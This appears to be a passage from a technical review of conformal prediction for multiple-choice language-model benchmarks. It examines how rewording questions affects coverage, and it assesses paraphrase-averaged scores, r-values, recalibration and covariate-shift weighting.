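A loss of coverage is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning. Suppose an exam question asks which drug lowers blood pressure without slowing the heart, and the paraphrase asks only which drug lowers blood pressure. Several options may now be right, but the answer key stays the same. A model that sensibly divides its probability among those options gives less to the keyed answer, and the experiment may record a miss that looks the same as one caused by sensitivity to wording.

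Xin and colleagues' rewriting program does little to prevent this. The rewriter receives the question without the answer options, so it cannot take into account which details distinguish them. The program keeps the first sentence of the output that ends in a question mark. It accepts that sentence if it is not empty, differs from the original and does not duplicate another rewording in the same batch, without checking whether the meaning has changed. The stricter template for failed attempts limits the question to 20 words, and the fixed rules used as a last resort make only small substitutions, such as "Which option" for "Which of the following".

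The procedure suits short factual questions, but MedQA questions come from medical licensing exams and typically describe a patient over several sentences before asking for a diagnosis or treatment. Shortening such a case to one sentence, let alone 20 words, could easily remove the symptom or test result that decides the answer. HellaSwag items are unfinished scenes, so making each one end in a question mark may change the task. By contrast, the fixed substitutions barely alter the question, which makes rewording look safer than it is. Xin and colleagues do not report how often the program reached each stage.

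They did measure how close the rewordings were to the originals. A sentence-embedding model turned both texts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors served as the similarity. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarities for the reworded questions were:

| Rewriter | CosmosQA | MedMCQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
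| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Average similarity on HellaSwag ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 across the paraphrase sets that Xin and colleagues examined, including those used in their own score. They attribute the low values to longer texts with more varied surface wording, and conclude that the paraphrases largely preserve meaning. That conclusion is hard to accept for HellaSwag without someone reading a sample. The similarities for Qwen3-8B's HellaSwag paraphrases were also surprisingly uniform for thousands of different scenes. Their standard deviation was only 0.02, compared with 0.11 on CosmosQA.

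High embedding similarity would not show that a paraphrase keeps the same correct answer either. Deleting "not" or changing a patient's age from 5 to 50 can reverse the correct answer while leaving the embedding nearly unchanged. Xin and colleagues also did not measure similarity on MedQA, where the coverage loss was largest.

If some rewordings destroyed the MedQA question completely and the rest had no effect, roughly 23% of the questions would have to be destroyed to lower coverage from 90.5% to 85.0%. This estimate assumes that coverage on destroyed questions would be about 67%, the rate for random sets, since the sets held about four of six options. That share is large, but a program that can cut a patient's history to 20 words might destroy that many. If the damage were milder, more questions would have to be affected. Medically trained readers could mark the rewordings that keep the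 same answer, and coverage on those questions alone would be a much better estimate of sensitivity to wording.

Another of Xin and colleagues' experiments suggests that the choice of rewriter affects coverage, but does not establish it. When Llama-3.1-8B reworded the test questions, LAC covered 87.17% on CosmosQA and 86.97% on HellaSwag, less than with the usual rewriter. Llama's rewordings were also further from the originals on both datasets. But the prediction sets contained 3.5 and 3.9 options, more than twice as many as Qwen3-8B usually produced on these datasets, so a different model may have answered the questions. Without that model's coverage on the original wordings, we cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the rewriter.

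### Independent tests

No independent test of conformal coverage under rewording seems to have appeared yet, for models released in 2026 or for older ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) comes close. It tests a method for keeping coverage on MMLU-based questions when the subject changes between calibration and use, but leaves paraphrase variation to future evaluations. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies another change after calibration, in which a model sees other models' answers before giving its own, and finds that clean calibration does not protect coverage. That attack leaves the question's wording unchanged, though, and the added answers can steer the model in a way that a neutral paraphrase doesn't.

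Language models wrote all the reworded test questions in Xin and colleagues' experiments, and the datasets were mostly English. Xin and colleagues suggest that stable uncertainty estimates may particularly help non-native speakers and people who use regional dialects, but they didn't test either group's wording. People's rewordings could be easier for a model than the machine-made ones, since people don't have to fit a patient's history into one sentence. They could also be harder, with spelling mistakes, missing context and local expressions that a language model would rarely produce when asked to rephrase an exam question.

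## Can a less wording-sensitive score restore coverage?

Coverage falls when rewording moves more true-label scores above the threshold than below it. If a score changed less from one wording to the next, fewer correct answers would cross the threshold, so the loss should shrink. Xin and colleagues built their paraphrase-aware (PA) score on this idea. It replaces the model's answer probabilities with those of a small trained classifier and averages them over six paraphrases of the question. In most of their tests, coverage fell less and the prediction sets were much smaller. Most of the benefit seems to come from the classifier, though. Averaging over paraphrases made the sets a little more stable but slightly lowered coverage, and averaging without the classifier lowered coverage a lot.

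### How the PA score works

For each question, the program goes through four steps:

1. Qwen3-8B writes six paraphrases. It receives the question without the answer options or any accompanying passage, and it samples with enough randomness to make the wordings differ. The program discards copies of the original and duplicates.
2. The answering model reads each paraphrase together with the answer options. The program takes the model's last hidden state at the final token, which in Qwen3-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers.
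3. A classifier turns each vector into probabilities for the six options. It is a neural network with two layers, the first of which reduces the vector to 256 or 512 numbers.
4. The program averages each option's probability over the six paraphrases and subtracts the result from one.

Write B(x) for the six paraphrases of question x, E(x′) for the hidden state of paraphrase x′, and P(y|E(x′)) for the classifier's probability of answer y. The mean version of the score is

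S_mean(x, y) = (1/6) · the sum of [1 − P(y|E(x′))] over all x′ in B(x)

This is the LAC score with averaged classifier probabilities in place of the model's own. Suppose the correct answer has probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.12 under the six paraphrases. The average is 0.21, so the score is 0.79. Individually, the paraphrases would give scores between 0.70 and 0.88, and with a threshold of 0.85, using only the last one would exclude the correct answer from the set.

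A weighted version gives more influence to paraphrases whose hidden states are close to that of the question as asked:

w(x, x′) = 1 / (1 + ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖)

S_weighted(x, y) = the sum of w(x, x′) · [1 − P(y|E(x′))], divided by the sum of the weights

The two versions gave almost the same results, within about 0.5 points of coverage and 0.02 options per set. This may be partly because hidden states of different wordings tend to be far apart. At distances of 60 and 70, for instance, the weights are 1/61 and 1/71, which differ by only 16%. A third version, which takes the highest of the six scores, is covered in the section on guarantees for every wording.

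Xin and colleagues fitted the classifier on 3,400 of each dataset's 4,000 labelled training questions and used the other 600 to choose settings. With the paraphrases, which keep the label of their original, that makes 23,800 training examples. The training loss has two parts:

L = L_CE + 0.5 · L_ECE

The first part of the loss, cross-entropy, is high when the classifier gives the correct answer a low probability. The second, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. If the classifier is about 80% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, the 20-point gap adds to the loss.

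The mean score uses only paraphrases of a question, not the question itself. When only the test questions are reworded, the calibration scores come from paraphrases of original questions and the test scores from paraphrases of reworded ones. These two sets of paraphrases should resemble each other more than an original question resembles its rewording, but the 90% guarantee carries over exactly only if they have the same distribution. A later section examines this assumption.

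### Coverage with the PA score

The table compares the PA score with single-wording scores in the six cases where the single-wording scores lost the most coverage. Calibration used original questions throughout.

| Model and dataset | Single wording: original → reworded | PA: original → reworded | Set size on reworded questions: single wording, PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 90.47% → 84.97% | 91.73% → 90.80% | 3.99, 3.52 |
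| Phi-3-small, MMLU | 90.00% → 87.17% | 90.67% → 91.50% | 5.49, 3.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, CosmosQA | 88.90% → 86.13% | 90.23% → 89.60% | 1.57, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 88.97% → 86.50% | 89.50% → 90.03% | 2.75, 2.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 90.17% → 87.73% | 90.00% → 89.63% | 2.50, 2.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, CosmosQA | 90.53% → 88.60% | 91.30% → 92.20% | 1.62, 1.31 |

The PA score lost less than one point of coverage in every case, even though its prediction sets were smaller. Comparing two scores on the cases where one did worst favors the other, because some of those losses were partly due to chance. But the 5.5-point loss on MedQA is too large to be mostly chance, and the PA score reduced it to 0.9 points.

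The results for Qwen3-8B on MMLU are harder to trust because Xin and colleagues report three different figures for what looks like the same measurement. With test-only rewording and a single threshold, the PA score's coverage was 92.07% in the main results, 87.10% in a later run and 85.5% on average over three random seeds. Chance can shift a single coverage figure by about 1.5 points, so it does not explain a spread of more than six. The average set had 2.26 options in the main results and 1.85 in the later run, so the main results probably used a more lenient threshold.

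Xin and colleagues don't explain the spread. Their main results and the later run also include quasi-conditional conformal prediction, whose threshold varies with the kind of question, and its figures are identical in both for all five general datasets. The two sets of results therefore probably share the same classifier and scores, and either the single threshold was different or one set includes figures from an older run. The 85.5% comes from a test with a fixed threshold and a classifier that Xin and colleagues describe as trained on clean questions, so training may account for part of that gap.

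The difference matters because the single-wording negative-log score covered 90.10% of the same reworded MMLU questions. If 85.5% is the right figure for the PA score, its coverage fell by 4.5 points on a dataset where the simpler score's coverage did not fall.

### What the classifier contributes

To separate the effects of the score's parts, Xin and colleagues tested several combinations of them with Qwen3-8B, rewording only the test questions. The figures are averages over the five general datasets and three seeds. Set change is the number of answers that enter or leave the prediction set when the question is reworded.

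| Source of the probabilities | Wordings per question | Accuracy on reworded questions | Coverage | Average set size | Set change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1 | 65.7% | 91.36% | 2.89 | 0.356 |
| Classifier on the model's probabilities | 1 | 70.2% | 89.74% | 2.20 | 0.237 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on original questions | 1 | 79.8% | 89.58% | 1.37 | 0.201 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained with paraphrases | 1 | 80.4% | 89.96% | 1.36 | 0.203 |
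| The same classifier (the full PA score) | 6 | 80.3% | 89.81% | 1.33 | 0.171 |
| The model itself | 6 | 65.5% | 86.11% | 2.04 | 0.579 |

The hidden-state classifier cut the average set size from 2.89 to 1.37 options using one wording per question and no paraphrases in training. Its 89.58% coverage is close to the target. LAC's near-total coverage of HaluDial inflates the 91.36% in the first row.

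A classifier that received only the model's six answer probabilities achieved a little under half of the reduction, bringing the set size down to 2.20. The rest comes from information in the hidden state that the answer probabilities don't reflect. A classifier that uses the hidden state can be stable across paraphrases even though Liu and Chu found that prompts with the same meaning have the most distant hidden states in late layers. Only some directions in the vector affect the classifier's output, and training can make it insensitive to directions that vary with wording but not with the answer.

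The classifier may be learning patterns specific to the datasets. "I don't know" and "None of the above" are never correct in them, which a classifier can learn from labelled examples, while the model's own probabilities may keep some weight on both. On the original MMLU questions, Phi-3-small's sets shrank from 5.60 options with the negative-log score to 3.59 with the PA score, a difference of almost exactly two, which matches the number of options that are never correct. On HaluSum, the classifier raised accuracy from 59.7% to 94.4%. One of the wrong options there is a faulty summary written by a language model, and the classifier may have learned to recognise such summaries by their style. The gains could be smaller for users whose questions lack these patterns.

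HaluSum is also a weak test of protection against rewording. A classifier that is right 94.4% of the time already exceeds the 90% target with one answer per question, and the program returns the top answer whenever a set would be empty. The PA score's 94.23% coverage on reworded HaluSum questions, with sets of 1.00 options, therefore mostly reflects the classifier's accuracy.

Adding paraphrases to the classifier's training data helped only slightly. Accuracy on reworded questions rose by 0.6 points, and the average shift in the true-label score between wordings fell from 0.060 to 0.057, but set change did not improve. Repeating the original questions to match the number of training examples gave no such gain, so the improvement came from the new wordings rather than the longer training.

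### What averaging contributes

With the classifier held fixed, averaging over six wordings instead of using one reduced set change from 0.203 to 0.171, or about 32 fewer answers entering or leaving a set per 1,000 questions. In a second study with different data splits, Xin and colleagues found that set change fell by 13% when they fitted the classifier and threshold on original questions, and by 5% when they fitted both on reworded ones. Averaging barely affected set size, reducing it by at most 0.04 options per question on any of the five datasets at roughly equal coverage.

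Averaging over six wordings did not protect coverage. In the second study, coverage with one wording fell from 90.58% on original questions to 90.40% on reworded ones, while coverage with six fell from 90.50% to 89.56%. In a separate run, coverage on reworded questions was 0.2 to 2.4 points higher with one wording than with six on all five datasets. Sets can become more stable while coverage gets worse, because averaging can reduce both the number of correct answers that leave the sets and the number that enter, but widen the gap between those numbers.

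The effect is much stronger for the model's own probabilities. Xiang Gao and colleagues had already pooled a model's responses to several versions of a prompt in SPUQ (2024), which produces one uncertainty value per question. A conformal set needs a value for each option, so Xin and colleagues' adaptation, "SPUQ-adapt.", averages each option's probability over the paraphrases and takes the negative logarithm of the average. The table compares it with the same logarithmic score computed from one wording.

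| Dataset | One wording: change in coverage (points) | Six wordings: change in coverage (points) | Six wordings: set size, original → reworded | Six wordings: coverage under full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.33 | −5.54 | 2.48 → 2.21 | 89.77% |
| CosmosQA | −1.93 | −3.34 | 1.65 → 1.53 | 90.20% |
| HellaSwag | −0.57 | −2.57 | 1.84 → 1.60 | 89.77% |
| HaluDial | +0.47 | −4.67 | 3.29 → 2.72 | 91.13% |
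| HaluSum | −0.83 | −1.60 | 2.68 → 2.49 | 89.73% |
| MedMCQA | −2.44 | −3.73 | 2.59 → 2.34 | 91.27% |
| MedQA | −5.50 | −8.14 | 4.05 → 3.72 | 88.80% |

Averaging made the loss larger on every dataset, and the mean loss rose from 1.5 to 4.2 points. On MedQA, coverage fell from 89.97% to 81.83%. In the three-seed comparison, set change rose from 0.356 to 0.579 and coverage fell from 91.36% to 86.11%, although about half of the coverage gap reflects the inflated LAC figure for HaluDial.

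Xin and colleagues attribute the instability to the missing classifier, but the set sizes suggest a more specific cause. With probabilities averaged over six wordings, the sets shrank on all seven datasets when the test questions were reworded, although the threshold stayed the same. That would happen if the averaged probabilities became more concentrated on a few options. Suppose the model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.60 under one of six wordings and almost zero under the others. The average is about 0.10, and calibration on many such questions produces a threshold that admits options at 0.10. If the model's probabilities agree more closely across the six paraphrases of a reworded question, the correct answer may get almost zero under all of them and drop out of the set.

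Paraphrases of a reworded question might well agree more than paraphrases of the original, because the first rewording has often cut the question to one sentence and removed details that later paraphrases could express differently. Coverage under full rewording returned to between 88.8% and 91.3% when the calibration scores also came from paraphrases of reworded questions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since calibrating on reworded questions would correct for other differences too. Measuring how much the six probabilities vary for original and for reworded questions would test it directly.

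### What the score costs

Writing the paraphrases takes far longer than answering the question. On one Nvidia B200 chip, Xin and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds for an MMLU question with LAC and 1.63 seconds with the full PA score. Across two datasets and two batch sizes, the PA score was 22.7 to 83.4 times slower than a single query, and paraphrasing took 67% to 97% of the time. When questions arrive one at a time, using fewer paraphrases saves little time, since two paraphrases still took 1.60 seconds. The classifier on a single wording took 19 milliseconds, about the same as LAC, so a developer could get most of the reduction in set size with almost no extra running time.

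Training the classifier also takes labelled questions that the single-wording scores can use for calibration. It may not need many, since with 1% of the usual training data, coverage on CosmosQA stayed at about 91% and the average prediction set grew from 1.34 to 1.60 options. Xin and colleagues ran this test only on original wordings, so it is unclear how few labels would be enough when only the test questions are reworded.

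Access to hidden states is a stricter requirement, because companies that sell access to a model through an API usually don't provide them. Averaging the hidden-state vectors over all tokens, instead of using the final token's vector, raised the average set size on CosmosQA from 1.13 to 2.58 options, although Xin and colleagues describe the score as robust to such choices.

When a model's hidden states are not accessible, they propose averaging 1 − p over the paraphrases, where p is the model's probability for an option. This is the raw average that lost coverage above, but without the logarithm. The next table gives coverage and average set size under test-only rewording with quasi-conditional thresholds.

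| Dataset | PA with hidden states | PA without hidden states | Negative-log score, one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.50%, 2.01 | 87.83%, 2.66 | 88.77%, 2.55 |
| CosmosQA | 90.67%, 1.39 | 88.43%, 1.76 | 89.17%, 1.90 |
| HellaSwag | 89.53%, 1.36 | 89.37%, 2.33 | 88.53%, 1.90 |
| HaluDial | 91.10%, 1.70 | 93.97%, 4.38 | 91.57%, 3.49 |
| HaluSum | 94.20%, 1.11 | 91.97%, 3.77 | 88.80%, 2.75 |

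Xin and colleagues compare this version with LAC and APS, which both gave larger sets. The negative-log score needs only one wording, yet its sets were smaller than this version's on four of the five datasets. On MMLU it also had higher coverage. These results give little reason to use six paraphrases without the classifier. This version also needs the option probabilities, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

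### Disagreement between wordings as evidence

An average discards how much an option's score varies across wordings. Two options can both average 0.20 even if one scores about 0.20 under every wording and the other scores 0.70 under a few and almost nothing under the rest. Zeng and colleagues use this variation to rank the options. They treat each observed score as a noisy measurement of the option's underlying score, which is the average it would have over many wordings. A higher score is better in this part of their method, unlike in LAC.

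In the version with a closed formula, the underlying scores θ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and an option's observed score f has noise variance σ². The best estimate of θ is then

(τ²f + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

This estimate is closer to the overall mean μ when the score is noisier. If μ = 0 and τ² = 1, an option with a score of 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.25 has an estimate of 1.2, while one with a score of 2.0 and a noise variance of 4 has an estimate of 0.4. The probability that θ is in the top quarter of all underlying scores is 88% for the first option and 38% for the second.

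The top quarter is an arbitrary cut, so the r-value combines all possible cuts. Let V_β be the probability that an option's underlying score is in the top fraction β. Then

r = the smallest β for which V_β ≥ λ_β

where λ_β is a cutoff chosen so that a share β of options passes at each level. A small r-value means that the option probably belongs near the top. The r-value then serves as the nonconformity score in ordinary split conformal prediction.

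Normal distributions fit probabilities poorly because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so Zeng and colleagues instead count how often an option ranks among the top k across the paraphrases. Suppose there are four options and 20 paraphrases. Option A ranks second under all 20, while option B ranks first under 10 and last under the other 10. If the cutoff were 60% for every k, A would qualify for the top two and have an r-value of 2/4. B is in the top one, two or three only half the time, so its r-value would be 4/4.

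Variation does not always count against an option, however. With μ = 0 and τ² = 1, the observed score an option needs to qualify for the top fraction β is

t_β = θ_β(1 + σ²) − z_β · σ · √(1 + σ²)

where θ_β marks the top fraction β of underlying scores and z_β depends on the cutoff λ_β. If θ_β is 1 and z_β is 0.5, the required score is 1.00 with no noise, 0.93 with σ = 0.3 and 2.76 with σ = 2. A little noise lowers the bar because the underlying score may be higher than the observed one. This seems to happen in practice. When GPT-4o graded a small Llama model's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, several answers had the same average grade of 9.9 out of 10. An answer with a standard error of 0.90 ranked ahead of one with 0.66.

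On multiple-choice questions, r-values reduced set sizes modestly. For LLaMA 1B on MMLU, with a 95% target, the average set shrank from 2.87 to 2.75 options on marketing questions and from 3.42 to 3.31 on clinical knowledge, compared with averaging the scores first. On three computer science subjects the reduction was below 0.01. Zeng and colleagues also compared four larger models:

| Model | r-value | Averaged score | Single score |
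|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 2.39 | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| Mistral | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.47 |
| Phi 3.5 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.24 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.94 | 2.08 | 2.07 |

Averaging alone had almost no effect here and gave slightly larger sets for Phi 3.5 and Qwen 7B. The r-value made sets 4% to 7% smaller than a single score did, a reduction of 0.07 to 0.17 options. Generating and evaluating 20 paraphrases with GPT-4.1 took two to three seconds per question, which is a long time for such a small reduction unless an application already asks each question several ways.

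With only four answer options, a score has little room to improve the ranking. Zeng and colleagues found larger gains when models that match images to text chose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels and the label descriptions were paraphrased. But the gain over a single score fell from 33.5% for the least accurate of eight models to 4.0% for the most accurate. If language models follow the same pattern, the newest ones would benefit least.

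Zeng and colleagues' experiments concern set size and stability. They computed scores the same way for calibration and test questions, and did not test what happens when only the test questions are reworded. Calibration ranks would then come from paraphrases of the original questions, and test ranks from paraphrases of the reworded ones. If paraphrases of reworded questions agree more closely, as the raw average's shrinking sets suggest, r-values could shift too.

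### Scores from inside the model

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, also look for a steadier signal in the hidden states, but they use every layer and don't train a classifier. They sample many answers to a question and measure how much the question raises the probability of each one. To do this at an intermediate layer, they pass that layer's hidden state through the model's final step, which converts a hidden state into next-token probabilities.

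For a sampled answer y of T tokens, let p_ℓ be the resulting probabilities at layer ℓ. The calculation is

H_ℓ(y|x) = −(1/T) · the sum of log p_ℓ(token | earlier tokens, question x)

I_ℓ = H_ℓ(y|no question) − H_ℓ(y|x)

LI = the sum of I_ℓ over all layers

If an answer's tokens have an average log probability of −2.0 at one layer without the question and −0.5 with it, that layer contributes 1.5. A layer where the question makes the answer less likely contributes a negative amount. Wang and colleagues rescale LI to run from 0 to 1 among the sampled answers to a question, average it over samples that give the same answer, and combine it, with equal weight, with the share of samples that gave that answer. The nonconformity score is one minus the result.

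The sets contain only sampled answers, so no score can recover a correct answer that the model never produced. If 15% of questions have no correct sample, coverage cannot exceed 85% at any threshold. Wang and colleagues drew 20 samples for each four-option question and 50 for each question in MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. They kept the calibration questions that had no correct sample, because removing them would make the calibration set easier than the test set.

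The researchers tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In some tests the calibration and test data matched, and in others they calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another. They report that their score balanced coverage and set size better than scores based only on the model's output, with the clearest gains when the subject changed. They don't claim to restore the guarantee in that case. Their theory concerns how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, which affects set size more directly than coverage.

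A change of subject differs from a change of wording because it also brings in new questions, which may be harder. A score can separate right answers from wrong ones well in a new subject and still shift when someone rephrases a question. Half of this score is the frequency of each answer among samples from a single wording, and in Cox and colleagues' trivia experiments, the spread of such samples depended partly on the wording.

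## Can calibration be matched to the wordings users send?

A developer can change the calibration, rather than the score, so that the threshold fits the wordings users will send. The simplest way is to reword the calibration questions. In experiments by Xin and colleagues, this brought coverage back to about 90% when the same program reworded both the calibration questions and the test questions. Other methods give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, or decline to answer questions that look unusual. Researchers designed and tested those methods for changes of topic, and there are specific reasons to doubt that they would correct for rewording.

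### Calibrating on reworded questions

A faithful paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original, so a developer can reword the calibration questions without labelling anything new. The reworded questions are then exchangeable with later questions from the same rewriter. The table shows the effect for Qwen3-8B with the negative-log score and a single threshold.

| Dataset | Coverage, test-only rewording | Coverage, full rewording | Set size, no rewording | Set size, test-only rewording | Set size, full rewording |
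|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.10% | 90.40% | 2.17 | 2.55 | 2.58 |
| CosmosQA | 88.60% | 90.67% | 1.57 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| HellaSwag | 89.23% | 90.20% | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| HaluDial | 91.40% | 91.53% | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.37 |
| HaluSum | 88.70% | 89.70% | 2.57 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| MedMCQA | 87.73% | 91.03% | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| MedQA | 84.97% | 89.00% | 3.97 | 3.99 | 4.35 |

Recalibration raised average coverage on reworded questions across the seven datasets from 88.7% to 90.4%. The average prediction set grew from 2.62 to 2.79 options, compared with 2.54 when nothing was reworded. On MMLU, sets grew from 2.17 options without rewording to 2.58 after rewording and recalibration. Almost all of that increase came from the rewording, which had already brought the sets to 2.55 options at the old threshold. On MedQA, nearly all of the increase came from the new threshold.

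Some of this increase in list length may be unnecessary. If the rewriter cut decisive details from some MedQA questions, the correct answers to those questions would get high scores and raise the threshold for every question. Users who describe a case fully would then get longer lists because of the rewriter's mistakes. Removing such rewordings from the calibration set would avoid this, but coverage would fall if real users leave out the same details.

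If users' own wordings produce higher true-label scores than Qwen3-8B's paraphrases do, coverage will again fall below 90%. Collecting and labelling real user questions solves this problem, but a small sample makes the threshold less precise. With 300 calibration questions, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. That is more than the 1.5 points by which rewording only the test questions lowered coverage on average over these datasets, so a small sample of real questions could do more harm than good where the loss is modest. Collecting real questions would be more worthwhile where the loss is larger, such as the 5.5 points on MedQA.

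### Calibrating on a mixture of wordings

A developer who expects several styles of wording can word each calibration question in one chosen at random. If users write in these styles in the same proportions, the prediction sets will contain the correct answer for 90% of their questions on average, but not necessarily for 90% in each style.

Suppose doctors and patients each send half of the questions to a medical system. At a threshold of 0.85, the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 96% of the doctors' questions and 84% of the patients'. Average coverage is 90%, but patients get a set without the correct answer four times as often as doctors. The average also depends on each group's share of the questions. If patients start sending 80% of them, coverage drops to 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 84% = 86.4%, even if nobody changes how they write.

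Separate thresholds could bring both groups to 90% coverage, but the system would have to know who wrote each question, and each threshold would rest on fewer calibration questions. Results from Xin and colleagues suggest how much the smaller number of questions matters. They clustered questions by meaning, let the threshold vary between clusters, and measured the coverage of their own score when only the test questions were reworded. Coverage was 85% or lower in about 11% of the smaller clusters but in only 2% of the largest third, which had more than about 320 calibration questions each. The clusters reflect topics rather than styles of wording, but small groups would cause the same problem if questions were grouped by style.

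### Weighting the calibration questions

When the mix of questions changes in a known way, a developer can correct the threshold without collecting new answers. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this by weighting each calibration question by a likelihood ratio:

w(x) = probability of x among new questions / probability of x among calibration questions

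Ordinary conformal prediction treats all n calibration scores equally. In the weighted version, calibration question xᵢ gets the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new question. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary score of infinity, which plays the role of the "+1" in the ordinary formula. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares at or below it add up to 90%. If all the ratios are equal, this is the ordinary threshold.

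Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the idea with two groups whose frequencies change, as in the medical example. When patients go from 50% to 80% of users and doctors fall to 20%, the patients' calibration questions get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the doctors' get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 would cover 98% of the doctors' questions and 88% of the patients'. The weighted average is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 88% = 90%, so the threshold rises from 0.85 to about 0.90. Average coverage then meets the 90% target, but coverage for patients is still below it at 88%.

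Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five features describing each one. They resampled the test data to make some conditions more common than in calibration. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8% when given the true ratios. Coverage also varied more between splits, because unequal weights make the calibration set effectively smaller. A common estimate of its effective size is

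n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 500 calibration questions from doctors and 500 from patients, the weights of 0.4 and 1.6 give an effective size of about 735.

The guarantee requires that the same text have the same distribution of correct answers before and after the shift. Faithful paraphrases satisfy this condition, but careless ones may not. In the earlier example, the rewriter dropped the requirement that a blood-pressure drug must not slow the heart. Someone who wrote the short question from scratch might have had a different drug in mind than the one in the answer key, and weighting texts cannot correct for that difference.

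### Why the ratio is hard to get for text

Any wording that users might send must also have had some chance of appearing in calibration, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. Otherwise the ratio involves dividing by zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. Rewording only the test questions comes close to this case. The rewriting program of Xin and colleagues rejects any output identical to the original question, so a reworded question would almost never occur in the original benchmark. If the ratio grows without limit, all the weight goes to the infinite score, and the set contains every option.

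Large finite ratios cause the same problem. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration questions whose weights add up to 1,000, the method returns every option once the new question's ratio exceeds about 111.

In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to distinguish new questions from calibration questions. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns probability p to a question being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). This estimate is very unstable when p is close to 1. The ratio is 99 at p = 0.990 and 199 at p = 0.995, so a difference of half a percentage point can determine whether the prediction set rules out any answers. A classifier could easily become that confident about machine-reworded questions because the program forces each one into a single sentence ending in a question mark, even though that format is a poor guide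 to which questions are hard for the language model.

A few large ratios can also weaken guarantees that apply to a particular calibration set rather than to the average over many. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of about 21 in one small group and 0.99 everywhere else, which implies that the group makes up about 0.05% of calibration cases and 1% of new ones. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, whereas the formula for effective size gives a reduction of only about 17%. The paper derives tighter guarantees and extends them to estimated ratios, but these still need calibration data that overlap with the new questions.

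### Weights from sentence embeddings

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* proposes DS-CP, a method meant to make weighting workable for text. DS-CP needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. A sentence-embedding model turns each question into 384 numbers, and a classifier trained on these vectors estimates the ratios. DS-CP also replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. This keeps a single unusual question from making the threshold infinite, and it gives one threshold for the whole batch.

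The share of weight at infinity is then at most 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. For a 90% target, the threshold is infinite only if that share exceeds 10%, which cannot happen when n_eff is above 81. If the calibration questions have little in common with the new ones, n_eff falls and the prediction sets grow.

The experiments calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with 16 open models and the LAC score. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage was well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on the median pair for several models. DS-CP raised median coverage for every model but made the sets modestly larger. Coverage improved most in the pairs where it had been lowest, which the paper presents as evidence that the method does more than enlarge all sets. But raising every threshold by the same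 amount could also produce this pattern, because more correct answers lie above the old threshold where coverage is lowest. Comparing DS-CP with a uniform threshold increase at equal average set size would be a stronger test.

These results concern differences in topic. The method's coverage bound depends on questions with similar embeddings having similar distributions of true-label scores. Chemistry and physics questions with similar embeddings may well be about equally hard for a model. Paraphrases are a harder case, because sentence embeddings are meant to place texts with the same meaning close together even when the wording differs. If the original and reworded questions have nearly the same embeddings, the classifier cannot tell them apart and all the weights stay near 1. DS-CP then gives almost the ordinary threshold, even though the language model's answer probabilities may have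 changed.

This could happen in part on CosmosQA and MedMCQA, where Xin and colleagues used the same embedding model and found high similarity between the original questions and Qwen3-8B's rewordings. A classifier might still detect a consistent difference in style. It would then give more weight to original questions that are written like rewordings, which would help only if those questions are about as hard for the model as the rewordings are. Running DS-CP on reworded questions would show whether the method helps, and the experiment would take little work because it needs no new labels or changes to the model.

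### Declining unusual questions

*SConU* leaves the threshold alone and filters the questions. It measures the model's uncertainty about each question by the entropy of its answer probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the options. For a new question with entropy u, it computes a p-value from the entropies u₁, …, u_N of the N calibration questions:

p = (1 + the number of calibration questions with uᵢ ≥ u) / (N + 1)

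The system declines to answer when p is at or below the tolerated error rate α. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.10, it declines a question if at most one calibration question has equal or higher entropy. Even if nothing has changed since calibration, it declines up to 10% of questions.

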